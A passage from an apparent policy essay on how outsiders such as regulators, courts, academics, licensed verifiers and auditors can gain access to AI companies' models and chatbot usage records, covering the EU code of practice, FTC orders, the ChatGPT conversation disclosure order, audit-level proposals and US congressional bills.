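The code of practice that accompanies the Act offers outsiders more. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to have independent evaluators test their most powerful models before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. After release, they agree to give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They can't retaliate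 against evaluators who publish their findings and follow some basic rules, and they normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

These are better publication terms than Apollo got from OpenAI, which can ask Apollo to remove the evidence for a conclusion. But they cover only access to models, not records of use, and the company writes the criteria for choosing evaluators. The code suggests but does not require working with academics and analysing logs to monitor a model. It also names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. A study of lonely users would fit loosely under harmful manipulation and not under the other three.

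Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, had already criticised the Act because it requires developers to test their models and assess risks but doesn't specify minimum conditions for outside scrutiny.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can study an industry even when it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025 it used this power to send orders to seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies. It asked how they make money from users' engagement, and how they test for and monitor harm before and after release, especially harm to children. The joint studies of ChatGPT left out minors, so the FTC may now know more about minors' use of chatbots than any university does.

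The companies answer such orders in writing, so the FTC's staff mostly see what each company reports about its records, not the records themselves. The FTC can't publish trade secrets, but it can publish general findings. This can take years, as when it sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Such investigations are confidential while they last. The FTC's complaint will describe some of the evidence if it sues or settles, but outsiders may learn nothing if it drops the case.

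### The order for ChatGPT conversations

The largest known transfer of chatbot conversations to outsiders resulted from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and other publishers brought similar claims. They wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their journalism for real users. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give them 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost all of these were irrelevant and proposed to search for the relevant ones itself. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

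OpenAI was in effect offering remote analysis, and the court had good reason to reject it, because conversations that contain no copied articles also matter to the case. They help show whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers or mostly does something else. Deployment researchers likewise need conversations that don't show a problem, so they can work out how common the problem is.

The sample is about 18 times as large as the one Chatterji and colleagues used, and this time people outside OpenAI can read the text. But a protective order limits the conversations to the lawyers and experts in the case, who may use them only for the lawsuit. The public will learn what the experts found if their figures appear in open court or in unsealed documents. A settlement could keep most of the findings private.

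The sample would also be of little use for the loneliness question. OpenAI had tens of billions of conversations, so a random 20 million is at most about one in 1,000. Someone with 1,000 conversations would contribute about one, so researchers could not follow that person over time.

In the same case, Judge Wang had ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had chosen to delete. That duty ended for new conversations in September 2025. Researchers would value such records, because deleted chats are probably among the most intimate. But users had good reason to be angry that nobody had asked them before keeping conversations they had deleted.

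### The privatisation of proof

Most people who sue over an AI system start with less evidence than the Times, which could show the judge articles that it had got ChatGPT to reproduce. According to Cen, Ismael and Zheng in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, other claimants often can't show that they need a piece of evidence without seeing more of the system, and the company doesn't have to let them see more until they show that need. Many cases are dismissed or settled at this stage. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof" because in practice the companies that hold the evidence decide what anyone can prove.

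Whether a court grants access to a program's source code can depend heavily on what has already been disclosed about the program, as two American criminal cases involving TrueAllele show. TrueAllele estimates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. In 2015 a California court refused to let a defendant examine its source code, partly because published articles explained the method and validation studies supported it. In 2021 a New Jersey court granted another defendant access, noting that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven validation studies himself and that the seventh acknowledged his involvement.

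The New Jersey defendant could also point to FST, a program based on the same method. An audit of FST's code had found that the program left out some of the DNA data, which nobody could have learned from the description of the method. The omission overstated the likelihood of guilt. This evidence helped the defendant, and it existed because someone had already examined a comparable system. Published research on chatbots could give future claimants similar evidence, which is also why a company's lawyers might advise against allowing it.

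Sometimes no record is left to disclose. In a Canadian case about software that helps immigration officers process visa applications, the authorities had deleted the relevant spreadsheets every day.

Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test to help judges recognise when a company's control of evidence blocks a claim that a court should be able to hear. Judges applying it would consider proportionality and feasible alternatives. One kind of access can often replace another, so a company that wants to protect its code might let the claimant run tests on the system instead. But claimants also need experts and computing power, and a family that obtains twenty million conversations can do little with them if its lawyer can't afford to have them analysed.

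Even a much fairer system of disclosure would serve only the parties to a case, so a researcher or the next family still wouldn't learn what the records contain.

### Tiers and intermediaries

In September 2026 a group of American organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the advocacy group ARI, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate about AI companies' new promises of openness. The letter, published by ARI (2026), says these promises "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asks for compulsory, independent audits. Others have proposed more detailed ways to require companies to give access, rather than leaving the decision to them.

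Strauss and colleagues propose tiered access to deployment data, which they compare to records of trades on financial markets. Academics would get capped samples, auditors would get more, and regulators would get whatever they could subpoena. Companies would run a secure API for outsiders, who could use the details of each model version to link changes in a chatbot's behaviour to changes in the model. They expect little extra cost, because companies already monitor their products with software that stores such records in similar formats.

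File formats are probably easy to settle, since privacy law was the main cause of Social Science One's delays. The cap is a more basic problem, because an academic with 100,000 conversations would find only about four cases of a harm that occurs once in 25,000. An auditor with ten million would find about 400, but might not be allowed to publish them. Academics, who are free to publish, would therefore know less about rare harms than auditors. A law could reduce this problem by letting academics choose which conversations fill their quota, such as those that set off the company's safety filters.

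Harrington and Vermeulen examined six developers' voluntary programmes for the Mozilla Foundation. They concluded that developers, because they decide who gets access, can favour research that suits their own priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. In seven of their eight recommendations, they ask companies to improve what they already do, for instance with cheaper API access and proper appeals for suspended accounts. In the eighth, they ask policymakers to create an "independently mediated" access programme, in which a body other than the developer would act as intermediary between researchers and the company.

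An intermediary can stop a company from choosing only researchers it favours, but Social Science One's experience suggests that an intermediary without legal force can't make the company deliver data on time. Legal force isn't enough either, since the regulators who decide on Article 40 applications have it and are far behind schedule. A mediated programme needs both a duty on the company to deliver data and a deadline for the mediator.

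### Licensed verifiers

An independent verification organisation would be a licensed private body that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, work out how such a body could get the evidence it needs:

1. Before testing, the verifier writes a plan that states the question, the version of the system and the evidence required.
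2. A separate oversight body, which also licenses verifiers, decides whether the request is proportionate.
3. A company that objects has to propose an alternative. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitration authority makes a binding decision.
4. If evidence is still missing, the verifier says so in its report, and can conclude that there was not enough evidence to judge.

Today, a company that withholds records may simply end up with no study. The plan's last step would instead lead to a public statement that the verifier could not reach a conclusion, which the company would find harder to present favorably.

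The evidence would include operational logs, complaints, and interviews with the organisations that use a system, as well as the developer's documents. Kalkar and colleagues propose requiring developers to share information with verifiers who examine how others use their models. They cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside software firm for its data and failed to give the state's auditors complete and timely records.

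Companies would pay into a common fund, and its administrator would choose the verifier for each job. Kalkar and colleagues propose this to avoid what happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks that didn't get a top credit rating from one agency could go to another. The verifier's full report would go to the company and the oversight body, and to a regulator or court if the company had to fix something. Standards bodies and policymakers would get combined, anonymized findings from many evaluations. The public would get a statement of what the verifier examined, the overall result and its limits.

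So the public would still have to trust the verifier, much as it now has to trust METR's conclusions about Anthropic. Agreed verification methods would make that easier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects to a similar plan from OpenAI because the plan's audits and evaluations rely on methods that do not yet exist. Kalkar and colleagues largely agree, and would add requirements gradually as methods improve. They also worry that evaluators and company staff belong to the same social circles and think alike about risk. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in how this is settled.

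American states have started to legislate. Illinois will require the largest developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. California has created an official status for verification organisations but doesn't require companies to use one. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five verifiers. Companies that pass can use the result as evidence in civil cases, which gives them a reason to take part but also to prefer a lenient verifier.

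The Illinois law and the federal proposals from the summer of 2026 concern catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues think this focus is much too narrow. A verifier set up to check whether AI systems help people with biological weapons has little reason to study how a chatbot affects its heaviest users.

### How deep an audit goes

"Independently audited" can mean anything from a few weeks of prompting to years of work inside the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of audit so that readers would know which kind was done. The last column gives their estimates from January 2026.

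| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Versions of one system through an API, and some internal information | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months | Internal safety documents, samples of training and testing logs, staff in several departments | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
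| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, with several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Possibly late 2027 |

At the first level, auditors mostly take the company at its word. At the second, they repeat some of the company's tests and check that they are examining the same model the public uses. They can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but would probably miss deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers, and the second level soon for the leading ones. METR's main assessment of Anthropic looks closer to the second level than the first, although METR studied a narrower question.

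An auditor who checked the data against Facebook's own systems could have noticed the missing users, but one who relied on Facebook's description of the data would not have.

Brundage and colleagues include addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm among the risks that auditors should cover, which makes their plan more relevant to ordinary users than most of the American laws. But at the first two levels they describe, auditors would mainly have access to models, internal documents and staff, so an auditor could learn whether a company had looked into addiction but still be unable to measure it.

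The levels also impose no obligations. Brundage and colleagues hope that government purchasing rules and insurers will push companies to accept audits. A legislature could require a certain level by law, but anything above the second level may not be possible yet. Outsiders can use a level to judge how far to trust a conclusion, but they don't see the evidence behind it. The full report would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while everyone else might get a summary or a redacted version.

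### Three proposals in Congress

Three proposals in the US Congress would turn some of these ideas into federal law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ on whether anyone outside the company and the government would get access.

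| Proposal | Who examines the company | Who gains access from outside company and government |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent verification organisations | The verifiers |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations, with government approval needed before release | The verifiers |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Apparently nobody |

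Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and they are probably right when it comes to controlling dangerous models. Government evaluators would test models before the company used them internally or released them, and the company could not dismiss its examiners for an unwelcome report. Celeste Maloy, the proposal's Republican sponsor, says it "brings in an outside set of eyes", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). But the US centre for AI testing has already stopped publishing its research, so giving government evaluators access does not guarantee that anyone else will learn from it.

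The FRONTIER Act would give private outsiders access. According to the official summary of the July version, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), each "very large" developer would have to retain a licensed verifier, which would see unredacted material. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on that version, says "very large" meant at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. That covers about five companies. A smaller companion chatbot would not be covered, as with Article 40.

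Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, praises the July bill for licensing competing verifiers and for letting the government revoke a licence. Competition could improve the verifiers' methods, but if companies choose their own verifiers, it could also reward the most lenient one, as it did with credit ratings. The threat of losing a licence would help only if the regulator noticed the leniency without help from the public, who would not be able to read the full reports.

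Hashim and colleagues mention no right of access for university researchers or journalists in any of the three proposals. Even if Congress passed all three, a sociologist who wanted ChatGPT's usage records would still have to ask OpenAI for them. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act are still collecting comments on their text, so they could add such a right, perhaps modelled on Article 40.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. The White House is moving faster and has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If this is ordinary hiring, the companies will again choose and pay their own auditors.
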